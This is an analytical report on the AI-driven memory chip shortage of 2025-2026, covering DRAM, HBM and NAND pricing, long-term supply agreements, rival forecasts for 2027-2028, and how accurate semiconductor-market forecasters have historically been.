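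Ageing can explain much of this difference, although it looks like a bet that the shortage will be over within five years. If a chip earns $40 million per megawatt at first and its rent falls by 29% a year, it earns an average of about $19 million over five years even if scarcity doesn't ease. That is close to the price of the best-paid five-year contract. The lower contract prices do seem to reflect some expected easing, but IREN signed the cheapest deal, with Microsoft, in November 2025, before rents rose. Cloud companies also accept less for long contracts because they can borrow against them.

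Other forecasts vary widely. Tunguz reported in April that Bank of America expected demand to exceed supply through 2029. That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) described buyers so worried about future supply that they paid above the current rate to secure it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with large holdings in AI companies, rejects the idea that this is an ordinary commodity cycle and expects hourly rents to reach hundreds of dollars as AI speeds up its own development. According to Silicon Data's research head, rents rose faster over the past year than forward prices had implied.

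## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, the shortage of memory for AI accelerators had spread to ordinary DRAM. In October 2025, large buyers paid $8.70 for a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard generation. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that they paid $48 in September 2026. This 5.5-fold rise in contract prices over eleven months exceeded even the rise in spot prices during the 1988 shortage. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

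### From glut to shortage

The shortage followed a severe glut. The contract price of an 8-gigabit chip of DDR4, the previous generation of memory, fell from $4.10 in July 2021 to $2.21 in November 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Unfinished 'Semiconductor Cold Spell'*. In 2023, there were 31 weeks of memory in stock, by TechInsights' count. Micron was selling at a loss and planned to cut its workforce by 15%, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). A new fab takes two to three years to build, so any fab that manufacturers postponed in 2023 could not add to supply in 2025 or 2026.

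Buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers in the spring of 2025. In May, Nvidia began negotiating its HBM purchases for 2026, and suppliers offered it much lower prices than in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. In the third quarter, cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected. They also began stockpiling DDR5 and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027, so some of the demand that started the shortage was for chips they did not yet need.

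TrendForce at first expected contract prices to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It raised this forecast to 18–23% in October and 45–50% in November, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). In October, TrendForce also expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, because three manufacturers were competing for orders and buyers had enough stock. It later reported that HBM prices were strengthening too.

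### Contract and spot prices to November 2026

Prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026. TrendForce forecast that prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, would rise 58–63% in the second quarter, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking site, forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the price path that TrendForce presented in Seoul on 18 November. The table adds TrendForce's forecasts for NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

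| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, change in contract price | NAND, change in contract price |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% | +8–13% |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5–10% | 0–5% lower |
| Second quarter of 2027 | +3–8% | Falling for all products |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% higher | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% higher | – |

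Nearly all of the growth in DRAM revenue came from higher prices. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint found that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, although a larger share of HBM in the total may account for some of the increase.

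Spot prices had stopped rising by late November. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that on 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 and an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip $42.71, both slightly less than in the previous session. The older chip cost about 40% more per gigabit, probably because it had become scarce as manufacturers moved capacity to newer products, as happened with the outgoing generation of DRAM in 1988.

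The gap between spot and contract prices may also be shrinking. In early November, Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory module maker Team Group, put it at 30–50%. If contract prices rose by 10–15% after September, as TrendForce forecast, the DDR5 spot price in late November was only 9–14% above them. Chen may have been referring to other chips, so this is weak evidence of easing.

Even if prices stop rising, they will remain far above their old trend. The contract price of 8 gigabits, or one gigabyte, was $2.94 in July 2019 and $2.21 in November 2022. Both prices came during gluts, and the decline between them was about 8% a year. At that rate, a gigabyte would have cost $1.60 in September 2026. The same rate of decline from the July 2021 peak gives $2.60. The actual price was $24, 9 to 15 times as much, so a return to trend would take a fall of about 90%, compared with 80% in the collapse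 of 1996.

### The HBM wafer trade-off

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same kind of wafer, but a wafer yields far fewer bits of HBM. Each HBM chip needs room for vertical connections to the chips above and below it and for a much wider data interface. One bad chip or connection can also spoil a whole stack. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation then entering production, needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits.

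Suppose the industry's wafers would yield 100 units of ordinary memory if manufacturers made no HBM. At Micron's ratio, moving wafers to HBM has the following effect.

| Share of wafers used for HBM | Ordinary memory | HBM | All memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| 20% | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 30% | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Each unit of HBM produced displaces three units of ordinary memory. If better processes raise the number of bits per wafer by 10% in a year while the share of wafers used for HBM rises from 10% to 20%, the supply of ordinary memory falls by 2% instead of growing by 10%.

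A rise in the HBM share can have a large effect on the price of ordinary memory. Suppose buyers want 15% more ordinary memory at last year's price, and each 1% increase in price reduces their purchases by 0.5%. The price has to rise by about 9% if the HBM share stays at 10%, and by 38% if it goes to 20%.

Manufacturers gain from the switch to HBM only while it sells for at least three times as much per bit as DDR5, ignoring the extra cost of stacking. In the second quarter of 2025, TrendForce found that HBM3E sold for more than four times as much, so it brought in at least a third more revenue per wafer. But HBM buyers negotiate prices a year at a time, so HBM prices had not kept up with the rise in DDR5 prices, and by mid-2026 some DDR5 was more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026).

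EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. DDR5 already cost $3 per gigabit in September 2026. If HBM4 takes three times as much wafer area per gigabit as DDR5, it would have to cost $9 per gigabit to bring in as much revenue per wafer. HBM4 may need more wafer area per bit than HBM3E, which would raise that price. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to move wafers back to DDR5 unless HBM customers pay more, and I-Connect007 reports that some have done so.

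AI developers can't avoid the shortage of ordinary memory by buying only HBM, because the price of one affects the supply of the other. Annual contracts delay the effect, so HBM prices could still be rising in late 2027 after DDR5 prices have levelled off. At TrendForce's prices, the 288 gigabytes of HBM4 that Nvidia announced for each Rubin accelerator would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

### Long-term supply agreements

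Cloud companies have responded to the shortage by signing agreements that reserve memory for several years. SK Hynix said in October that signed agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 권 reports that the company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, but this includes agreements that it was still negotiating and that customers could still withdraw from.

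The agreements protect the buyers who have them. Some cap prices, according to TrendForce, and in July DRAMeXchange expected them to slow the rise in server memory prices. Other buyers have to compete for the remaining supply. Han (2026) reports in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that new agreements were expected to worsen the imbalance in 2027.

Supply agreements make the open-market price of memory swing more. Suppose buyers want 100 units at the usual price, manufacturers can supply 90, and each 1% increase in price reduces purchases by 0.2%. If everybody buys on the open market, the price rises by about 70%. If half the buyers have agreements and receive their full 50 units, the others want 50 but get 40, and the open-market price triples. Agreements also make the price fall further in a glut. With a supply of 110 units, the open-market price falls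 by 38% if nobody has an agreement and by 60% if half the buyers do.

Companies outside the agreements therefore describe a much worse shortage than the industry totals suggest. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Total output can't be falling that much, because manufacturers are getting more bits out of their existing fabs. The sources probably meant the supply left for module makers and other smaller buyers. Chen said that even with contracts, Team Group could not get enough chips, so the company paid a premium on the spot market.

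No one yet knows how well the agreements will hold when prices fall. In the autumn of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned DRAM purchases for 2027, but only purchases not covered by their agreements, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. This did not seriously test the agreements, because North American companies quickly bought the chips and prices kept rising. A customer bound to pay twice the market price would have much more reason to renegotiate.

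### Rival forecasts

On 25 November, TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts, and two days later it published a base case and a pessimistic case. In the base case, conventional DRAM prices rise more and more slowly in 2027, level off in the second half of the year, and fall in 2028. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that the first broad decline comes in the first quarter of 2028 in the base case and one quarter earlier in the pessimistic case, in which buyers also start using up their stocks.

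第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reproduces a TrendForce statement that DRAM contract prices are at growing risk of falling in 2028. TrendForce's reasons all concern demand: US policy could slow data centre construction, Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies, and international tensions were affecting where advanced chips could go. Companies in the supply chain were therefore reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. TrendForce said it was too early to tell how much these events would reduce demand.

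Other forecasters disagree about both years.

| Forecaster | Date | Sells memory | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | No | Prices stabilise around mid-year | – |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | No | Gap between supply and demand narrows significantly | Growth in 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | No | Prices level off in the second half | Prices fall from the first quarter of 2028 |
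| Gartner | 2026 | No | No material rebalancing | Rebalancing in 2028 at the earliest |
| Team Group | November 2026 | Yes | Worst until mid-year, no fall in prices | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Yes | Shortage | Shortage through 2028 |
| Deloitte | 2026 | No | Shortage | Relief in 2029 or 2030 |
| SK Hynix | July 2026 | Yes | Worst year ever for supply | Demand exceeds supply beyond 2030 |

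Companies that sell memory tend to predict a longer shortage than others do, and their forecasts encourage customers to sign agreements and investors to buy shares. TechSpot reports that SK Hynix had just raised about $26.5 billion in a US share offering when its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicted that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030. The gross margin of Team Group, another memory seller, reached 49% in the third quarter. But manufacturers also see orders that outsiders don't, and Deloitte, which sells no memory, expects relief almost as late as SK Hynix does.

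Some of the forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Neither TrendForce nor Team Group expects prices to fall in 2027, and TrendForce expects DRAM to remain undersupplied that year. Prices can start falling before supply and demand balance near the old price, so a decline in early 2028 is compatible with balance later that year.

Sigmaintell and SK Hynix contradict each other about 2027. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects more DRAM capacity and changing demand to narrow the gap between supply and demand (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). SK Hynix's Kwak said that demand was still growing while the company's capacity was limited. TrendForce's view of supply is closer to Kwak's. In July its DRAMeXchange division wrote that construction, equipment installation and material preparation would keep new fabs from ramping up meaningfully until the second half of 2027.

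Small differences in expected demand are enough to produce such different forecasts. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, shipments grew by 4% and the average price rose 4.5-fold. If each 1% increase in price reduced purchases by 0.5%, demand at the old price must have more than doubled. If it reduced purchases by only 0.2%, demand grew by about 40%, which is easier to believe. At 0.2%, prices would also be very sensitive to further changes in demand.

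DRAMeXchange expects the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027. If demand at a given price grew by 35%, prices would rise by 36%. If demand grew by 20%, prices would fall by 25%, and if it did not grow at all, they would fall by 70%. Real buyers will not respond so uniformly across such a wide price range, but nobody can forecast AI companies' demand for memory to within 15 percentage points. An earlier TrendForce forecast, in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*, put total memory revenue in 2027 at $842.7 billion. TrendForce's later forecast was about $1.57 trillion, even after the cut in November.

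### The structural case

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues that this cycle looks different from earlier ones. Customers have signed long-term agreements, profit margins are higher than at past peaks, and HBM costs little more than ordinary DRAM, so manufacturers can earn well from both. It also argues that current forecasts largely omit future demand from robots. However, high margins are poor evidence of a lasting change, because they give manufacturers a reason to expand production.

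The argument that manufacturers would invest cautiously has already weakened. In December 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix, which together had about 70% of the DRAM market, told investment banks they were wary of expanding aggressively. Some people concluded the boom could last well past 2028, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). By July 2026 all three large manufacturers were adding capacity and had new fabs on the way, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). SK Hynix planned to spend the money from its share offering on more factories. Similar promises of restraint did not prevent the bust of 2019.

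AI demand is the strongest part of the case. When Chinese companies cut orders, North American companies bought the chips within weeks. Phone makers have been unable to compete, and Herbst reports that IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026. In August TrendForce projected that the largest cloud companies would increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

However, those projections also imply that memory is crowding out everything else. If total spending was 100 in 2025, it is 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory's share rises from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027, so spending on memory more than doubles, from 93 to 202, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, falls from 105 to 95. Cloud companies could hardly install much more memory while spending less on the machines that use it, unless those machines became cheaper.

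Some buyers have already economised by switching from server memory modules of 96 and 128 gigabytes to modules of 32 and 64, according to DRAMeXchange. TrendForce suggests that cloud companies could also design AI systems with less memory. Redesigns take time, so buyers who could barely reduce their purchases in 2026 may be able to reduce them considerably by 2028.

### The cyclical case

Much of the planned capacity will arrive at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM and NAND contract prices to climb again in Q2* reports that TrendForce did not expect large volumes from new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, gives the same dates and points out that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived.

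Chinese manufacturers could add to the surplus, since they are not bound by the investment plans of the big three. The *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that TrendForce expected the output of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to grow much faster than the industry average. The company is also developing HBM and using Chinese equipment, according to a January 2026 issue. CXMT's effect on world prices depends on how many chips it can make with that equipment and how many foreign customers will buy them.

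Manufacturers could also make more ordinary memory without a new fab by converting HBM lines. Suppose HBM uses 25% of wafers and AI companies cut their orders, so manufacturers move 10 percentage points back to ordinary DRAM. The supply of ordinary memory then rises by 13%. If purchases respond to price as weakly as in the earlier examples, the price falls by almost half. The trade-off between HBM and ordinary memory that worsened the shortage would therefore also deepen a glut, probably sooner than construction schedules suggest.

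Stockpiling is harder to measure. At the end of 2025, large cloud companies and the biggest PC and phone brands had steady stocks, while module makers and server manufacturers were running low, according to the *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). DRAMeXchange expected buyers to build up stocks of server memory in the second half of 2026. These purchases will stop when buyers have enough. Cloud companies also stockpiled memory before the bust of 2019.

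NAND shows how quickly such a boom can reverse. The same companies make much of it, AI servers also use it, and its contract price was rising faster than DRAM's in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese cloud companies then cut their 2027 orders for storage drives because they could not get enough GPUs, had large stocks and were slow to earn money from AI. North American buyers did not fill the gap. PC and phone makers were expected to use less storage per device, while manufacturers were on course to increase output by 25–30%. China's YMTC already supplied 14% of the world's shipments. 권 reports that TrendForce expects prices to fall from the first quarter of 2027, only three quarters after increases of more than 70%.

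DRAM is different because HBM takes up some of its capacity and North American demand has so far absorbed every cancelled order. But this also makes DRAM more dependent on a few companies' AI budgets. If one of the largest cloud companies cut its spending, few other buyers could afford the chips at current prices. Neoclouds may pose less of a risk. Samsung's strategy chief, Kim Yong-kwan, said in November that their financial problems would do limited damage because they made up only about 8% of the market.

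### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The forecast for the first half of 2027 is much the same in both cases. New fabs will not yet be producing much, and agreements already cover a large share of output, so DRAM should stay scarce and contract prices should keep rising unless AI spending falls suddenly.

The two cases begin to diverge in the second half. In the cyclical case, contract prices level off, spot prices drop below them and buyers start using up their stocks. In 2028 new fabs add supply faster than demand grows, contract prices fall sharply and customers try to renegotiate their agreements. In the structural case, prices keep rising through 2027 and stay near their peak in 2028 even as the new fabs open, because AI companies buy the extra output and renew their agreements on similar terms.

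The cyclical case is more likely for prices. It only requires demand growth to slow while capacity now under construction comes into use, and NAND is already following that path. The timing is less certain. A cut in AI spending could end the shortage in 2027, while continued rapid growth could extend it to 2029 or beyond. A forecast that ends in 2027 should still treat the shortage as structural.

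Memory might stay expensive even after the shortage ends. Jeff Pu of GF Securities, a Chinese broker, expects prices to halve in 2028, from a peak of $16 per gigabyte to $8, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. In his most extreme scenario, they fall by 75% to $4, still well above the $1.60–2.60 that the old trend implied for 2026. His peak is below the $24 that buyers paid for DDR5 in September 2026, probably because it is an average that includes cheaper products and agreements. In TrendForce's base case, the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip would cost between $57 and $66 at the end of 2027. If that price halved in 2028, the chip would still cost more than three times as much as in October 2025.

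## How accurate chip-market forecasters have been

Forecasts for memory in 2028 range from prices halving to a shortage lasting past 2030. The record of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how far off such predictions usually are, and in which direction.

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an association of chip makers, has published forecasts for decades. According to WSTS, member companies submit their expectations for the next four years, and their marketing experts agree on a consensus every spring and autumn. Its 66 members made roughly 80% of the world's chips in 2008, according to InternetNews' *Chip Industry Leaders See Shrinking Market Ahead* (2008). They forecast sales in dollars, which combine price and quantity, so their record shows how well they predict booms and busts rather than shortages.

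### WSTS forecasts since 2001

The table compares WSTS's autumn forecasts for the following year with the results. Errors are actual growth minus forecast growth, in percentage points. The last column shows the error from assuming that growth would stay the same as the year before. The 2001 forecast comes from the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2000), and the 2025 forecast comes from Electronics360's *SIA* (2024).

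| Year | Source of forecast | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Error | Error if growth is assumed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Computable | 20.3% | −32% | −52 | −69 |
| 2009 | WSTS (2008) | −2.2% | −11.5% | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| 2010 | WSTS (2009) | 12.2% | 31.8% | +19.6 | +43.3 |
| 2017 | WSTS (2017) | 6.5% | 21.6% | +15.1 | +20.5 |
| 2018 | WSTS (2017) | 7.0% | 13.7% | +6.7 | −7.9 |
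| 2019 | WSTS (2018) | 2.6% | −12.0% | −14.6 | −25.7 |
| 2020 | WSTS (2019) | 5.9% | 6.8% | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| 2021 | WSTS (2020) | 8.4% | 26.2% | +17.8 | +19.4 |
| 2022 | WSTS (2021) | 8.8% | 3.3% | −5.5 | −22.9 |
| 2023 | WSTS (2022) | −4.1% | −8.2% | −4.1 | −11.5 |
| 2024 | WSTS (2023) | 13.1% | 19.7% | +6.6 | +27.9 |
| 2025 | Electronics360 | 11.2% | 26.2% | +15.0 | +6.5 |
| 2026 | WSTS (2025) | 26.3% | 126.6% | +100.3 | +100.4 |

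The 2017 forecast dates from February 2017, when WSTS already had full-year 2016 sales, which gave it an advantage over the other forecasts. The results for 2009 and 2026 are WSTS's estimates from late in those years. The 2026 estimate, published on 1 December, comes from IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). For 2001, the last column uses the 37% growth Dataquest expected for 2000, as reported in ABC News' *Demand for Chips Strong* (2000).

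From 2017 to 2025, WSTS's forecasts of annual chip-market growth were off by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Assuming each year's growth would match the previous year's would have given an average error of 17.9 points, but this benchmark is easy to beat because chip booms tend to reverse. A harder benchmark is to predict the same growth rate every year. The best constant rate for those nine years was 13.7%, which nobody could have known in advance, and its average error was 11.5 points. WSTS's forecasts, which draw on chip makers' inside knowledge, were only about two points better.

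Including 2026 almost doubles WSTS's average error, to 18.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for a forecast of unchanged growth. Across all 13 years in the table, the averages are 20.6 and 29.4. The 13-year averages overstate the usual error because the table includes 2001, 2009 and 2010 for their unusually large swings. WSTS did much better in the recovery after 2001. In October 2002 it forecast sales of $165.9 billion for 2003, according to Vision Systems Design's *WSTS trims 2003 chip market estimate* (2002). Actual sales were about $166 billion, judging by the growth rate in WSTS (2004).

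### Where the largest errors fall

Between 2017 and 2025, WSTS's average error was smaller at turning points than in other years. It was 6.6 points in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, when the market switched between growth and decline, and 12.0 points in the other five years. The four largest errors, each about 15 to 18 points, came in the three years of strongest growth and the year of steepest decline. Large errors are more likely at turning points when the swing is large, as in 2001 and 2010.

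In eight of the nine years, WSTS correctly predicted whether growth would speed up or slow down, although a constant forecast of 8% would have been right in seven. WSTS was too cautious about the size of the change. Its forecasts ranged from −4.1% to 13.1%, while actual growth ranged from −12.0% to 26.2%. Some caution is sensible because a good forecast should vary less than the outcome, but a line fitted to the nine years suggests that each extra point of forecast growth went with about 2.2 points of actual growth. With so few years, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.8.

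Memory accounted for most of the fall in sales or the forecast error in three of the years with large swings. It made up about nine-tenths of the fall in world chip sales in 2019, 85% of the amount by which WSTS underestimated sales in 2024, and 88% of the error in 2026. WSTS had expected sales of other chips to grow by 21% in 2026 and now expects about 38%, an error of 17 points, which is normal for a boom. The memory error that year came mainly from failing to predict prices, since DRAM shipments have barely grown. In 2021, however, the shortage affected nearly every kind of chip, and memory made up only a fifth of the error.

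Independent forecasters tend to miss the same booms. At the start of 2017, the average forecast was for 5% growth, according to SEMI, an association of chip equipment makers, and Gartner (2017) predicted 7.2%. In late 2020, Electronic Specifier's *Will there be a semiconductor boom in 2021?* (2020) reported forecasts for 2021 ranging from 4.2% to 14%. Actual growth was almost twice the highest forecast. For 2025, Gartner (2024) forecast 14% and WSTS forecast 11.2%, both far below actual growth. A forecaster who treats the range of published forecasts as the range of likely outcomes will therefore be overconfident.

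Forecasts are occasionally almost exact. IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Grow 20.2% in 2024 to $633 Billion* (2023) overestimated growth by half a percentage point, while WSTS predicted 13.1% in the same month.

### Revisions that do not go far enough

WSTS updates its forecasts every quarter, and the updates have usually moved in the right direction but not far enough. The table shows successive forecasts for the same year. The 2001 forecasts are from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2001).

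| Year | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 22%, then about 10% in February 2001 | −32% |
| 2009 | 5.8% in May 2008, −2.2% in November | −11.5% |
| 2019 | 2.6% in November 2018, −3.0% in February 2019 | −12.0% |
| 2021 | 8.4% in November 2020, 19.7% in mid-2021, 25.6% in November 2021 | 26.2% |
| 2022 | 8.8% in November 2021, 10.4% in March 2022, 16.3% in June, 13.9% in August, 4.4% in November | 3.3% |
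| 2023 | 5.1% in June 2022, 4.6% in August, −4.1% in November | −8.2% |
| 2026 | 26.3% in December 2025, 89.9% in June 2026 | 126.6% |

In six of these seven years, a forecaster who saw the first revision and expected further revisions in the same direction would have been right. The exception is 2022. SemiWiki's *The worldwide semiconductor market is expected to increase 16.3 percent in 2022* (2022) reported WSTS's most optimistic forecast for the year in June, the month Micron told investors that memory demand had dropped. Extrapolating from the first revision therefore fails at the top of a boom, when it would be most expensive to do so.

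The forecasts for 2027 are still rising. WSTS now expects growth of 44.1%, up from 26.6% in June (WSTS, 2026). Figures that Gartner (2026) published in August imply about 25%.

### Experts against statistical models

*Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) compared WSTS's experts with statistical models over a much shorter horizon. It used forecasts of quarterly sales in 110 product categories from January 2018 to August 2023. The models used only each category's past sales.

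When the models had data up to the end of the previous quarter, the best model's average percentage error was 9% larger than the experts'. However, the experts meet about halfway through the quarter they are forecasting, so they probably know their own companies' sales for its first month. When the models also had the first month's sales, the best model's error was 39% smaller than the experts'.

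This suggests that much of the experts' advantage came from having newer data. But forecasting a quarter when one of its three months is already known is easier than forecasting a year ahead. The study did not test horizons longer than a quarter, so it cannot show whether a model would have predicted the bust of 2019 or the boom of 2021.

### Forecasts of the 2023 downturn

In late 2022, forecasters agreed that chip sales would fall in 2023 but disagreed about how much. Gartner (2022) predicted a decline of 3.6% and WSTS 4.1%. SemiWiki (2022) reported predicted declines of 6% from IC Insights, 14% from Semiconductor Intelligence and 22% from Future Horizons. Sales fell by 8.2%, so IC Insights came closest. The average of the five forecasts was 9.9%, which was closer than any individual forecast, although this is only one year.

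Future Horizons, a British research firm run by Malcolm Penn, predicted the 2023 fall in chip sales long before the others. In January 2022 Penn warned of a crash, and in June he expected sales to fall in 2023 while WSTS was still forecasting growth. But his forecast for sales growth that year was almost 14 percentage points too low. First-quarter sales were 21.3% lower than a year earlier, according to SemiWiki, so Penn was about right for the start of the year but missed the recovery that followed.

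In *The Case for a Mild Slowing in 2023*, TechInsights analyst Hutcheson expected a decline in the low single digits, with a good chance of a better result, arguing that companies now controlled their inventories better and that the industry had become less volatile. The actual decline was almost exactly 8%, the average the article gives for the 13 downturns since 1963. Using that average without adjusting it for structural change would have produced a more accurate forecast.

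### Scoring the predicted end dates

The forecasts of when shortages would end, reported in the earlier sections, can be scored on three points:

- **Kind:** the forecaster correctly treated the shock as transitory, cyclical or structural.
- **End date:** the predicted date is within two quarters of the actual one. A year or half-year counts as its midpoint, and "at least until" or "not before" counts as the date named.
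- **Chip type:** the forecaster correctly said which chips would stay scarce longest. A dash means that the forecast concerned only one product or market.

The actual end dates are mid-1989 for DRAM, mid-2012 for hard drive output, mid-2022 for PC and memory chips, mid-2023 for car chips, June 2022 for graphics cards and early 2025 for advanced packaging. The packaging date is when Epoch AI stopped considering packaging the tightest constraint, which is not quite the same as the end of a shortage. An "independent" forecaster neither sold nor bought the products.

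| Shortage | Forecaster | Position | Kind | End date | Chip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Some analysts, September 1988 | Independent | Right | Right | – |
| DRAM | Moore (Intel), September 1988 | Seller | Right | Right | – |
| DRAM | Garfinkel, 1988 | Independent | Right | Right | – |
| Hard drive output | Luczo (Seagate), November 2011 | Seller | Right | Right | – |
| Hard drive prices | Industry pundits, 2011 | Independent | Wrong | Too early | – |
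| Hard drive prices | iSuppli, June 2012 | Independent | Partly right | Too early | – |
| Pandemic | Robbins (Cisco), April 2021 | Buyer | Right | Right for PC chips only | None named |
| Pandemic | Gartner, May 2021 | Independent | Right | Right for PC chips only | Wrong |
| Pandemic | Su (AMD), September 2021 | Seller | Right | Right for PC chips only | None named |
| Pandemic | IDC, September 2021 | Independent | Right | Right for PC chips only | Wrong |
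| Pandemic | Gelsinger (Intel), October 2021 | Seller | Right | Right for car chips only | None named |
| Pandemic | Deloitte, late 2021 | Independent | Right | Right for car chips only | Wrong |
| Pandemic | Morningstar, December 2021 | Independent | Right | Too late | None named |
| Pandemic | GM, Ford and Hyundai, early 2022 | Buyer | Right | Too early | – |
| Pandemic | Gartner, April 2022 | Independent | Right | None given | Right |
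| Pandemic | Gelsinger (Intel), April 2022 | Seller | Right | Too late | None named |
| Graphics cards | Tom's Hardware, June 2021 | Independent | Right | Too early | – |
| Graphics cards | Tom's Hardware, July 2021 | Independent | Right | Right | – |
| Packaging | TSMC, July 2023 | Seller | Right | Right | – |
| Packaging | Liu (TSMC), September 2023 | Seller | Right | Right | – |
| Packaging | Wei (TSMC), July 2024 | Seller | Right | Too late | – |
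| AI accelerators | Cahn (Sequoia), June 2024 | Independent | Not yet known | Too early | Wrong |
| AI accelerators | Cheah, October 2024 | Buyer | Not yet known | Too early | Wrong |
| AI accelerators | Crosley, December 2025 | Independent | Not yet known | Too early | Wrong |

Of the 24 forecasts, seven had the right end date and six were right for only one group of chips. Ten were wrong and one gave no date.

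Nearly all the forecasters were right about whether a shock was cyclical or structural, but that took little skill. Most of the shortages were cyclical, so always predicting a cyclical shortage would have been just as accurate. Pundits missed the one clear structural change, which was in hard drive prices. Predicting which chips would stay scarce was much harder. Of the nine forecasts for the pandemic shortage as a whole, only Gartner's of April 2022 got this right.

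The table excludes forecasts made less than two quarters before a supply shock ended, because almost any predicted date would have counted as right. Most of these forecasts concerned repairs to damaged plants, and they were generally either accurate or too cautious.

### Sellers, buyers and independent analysts

Sellers had the best record, with four of their eight dates right and two more right for one group of chips. Independent forecasters gave 13 dates, of which three were right and three were half right. None of the three buyers gave a date that was fully right, and only Robbins's was half right.

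This is surprising because sellers have the most to gain from predicting a long shortage. But they also know more than outsiders about orders and construction schedules. TSMC's two correct forecasts were about packaging lines it was building itself. Moore's company no longer made DRAM, so he had little reason to exaggerate that shortage.

The direction of the errors shows the forecasters' incentives more clearly. Seven of the ten wrong dates were too early, and none of those came from a seller, while two of the three late dates did. Buyers want shortages to end and have to reassure their own investors that they will. SK Hynix, a seller, forecasts that the memory shortage will last beyond 2030. These errors are a reason to suspect that is too long, though there are too few of them to calculate a correction.

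WSTS's forecasts were too low in six of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, which looks more like caution than salesmanship, even though its members are sellers too. A consensus forecast also averages out members' extreme expectations, and an analyst who misses a boom along with everyone else probably suffers less than one who is alone in wrongly predicting a crash.

Sellers are less cautious when they describe the industry in general. After more than 25 years of covering the industry, Foremski wrote in *The Chip Industry's Boom And Bust Cycles* (2009) that its leaders announce the end of the boom-and-bust cycle about every four years and are always wrong.

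### Vague dates and memorable forecasts

Many forecasts are too vague to score fairly. The "obvious improvement" that industry sources predicted for hard drives in 2011 could mean a full recovery or a slightly smaller shortage. Su forecast when the pandemic shortage would ease, but not when it would end.

Even a forecast that names a single year is imprecise. If a forecast of "2023" counted as right when the shortage ended within two quarters of any part of that year, it would be right for any end date from July 2022 to June 2024. By that rule, Morningstar's forecast and Gelsinger's April 2022 forecast would both be right for car chips.

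People also remember striking forecasts that came true and forget the rest. Semiconductor Intelligence's *Future Horizons wins SI best 2021 forecast award* names Penn's firm as the most accurate for 2021, although its forecast of 18% was eight points too low. Such awards have a winner even when all the forecasters are equally good, and with ten of them there is a 28% chance that at least one wins twice in three years. Downturns have come about once every four years since 2000, so someone who predicts a crash every year will also be right eventually.

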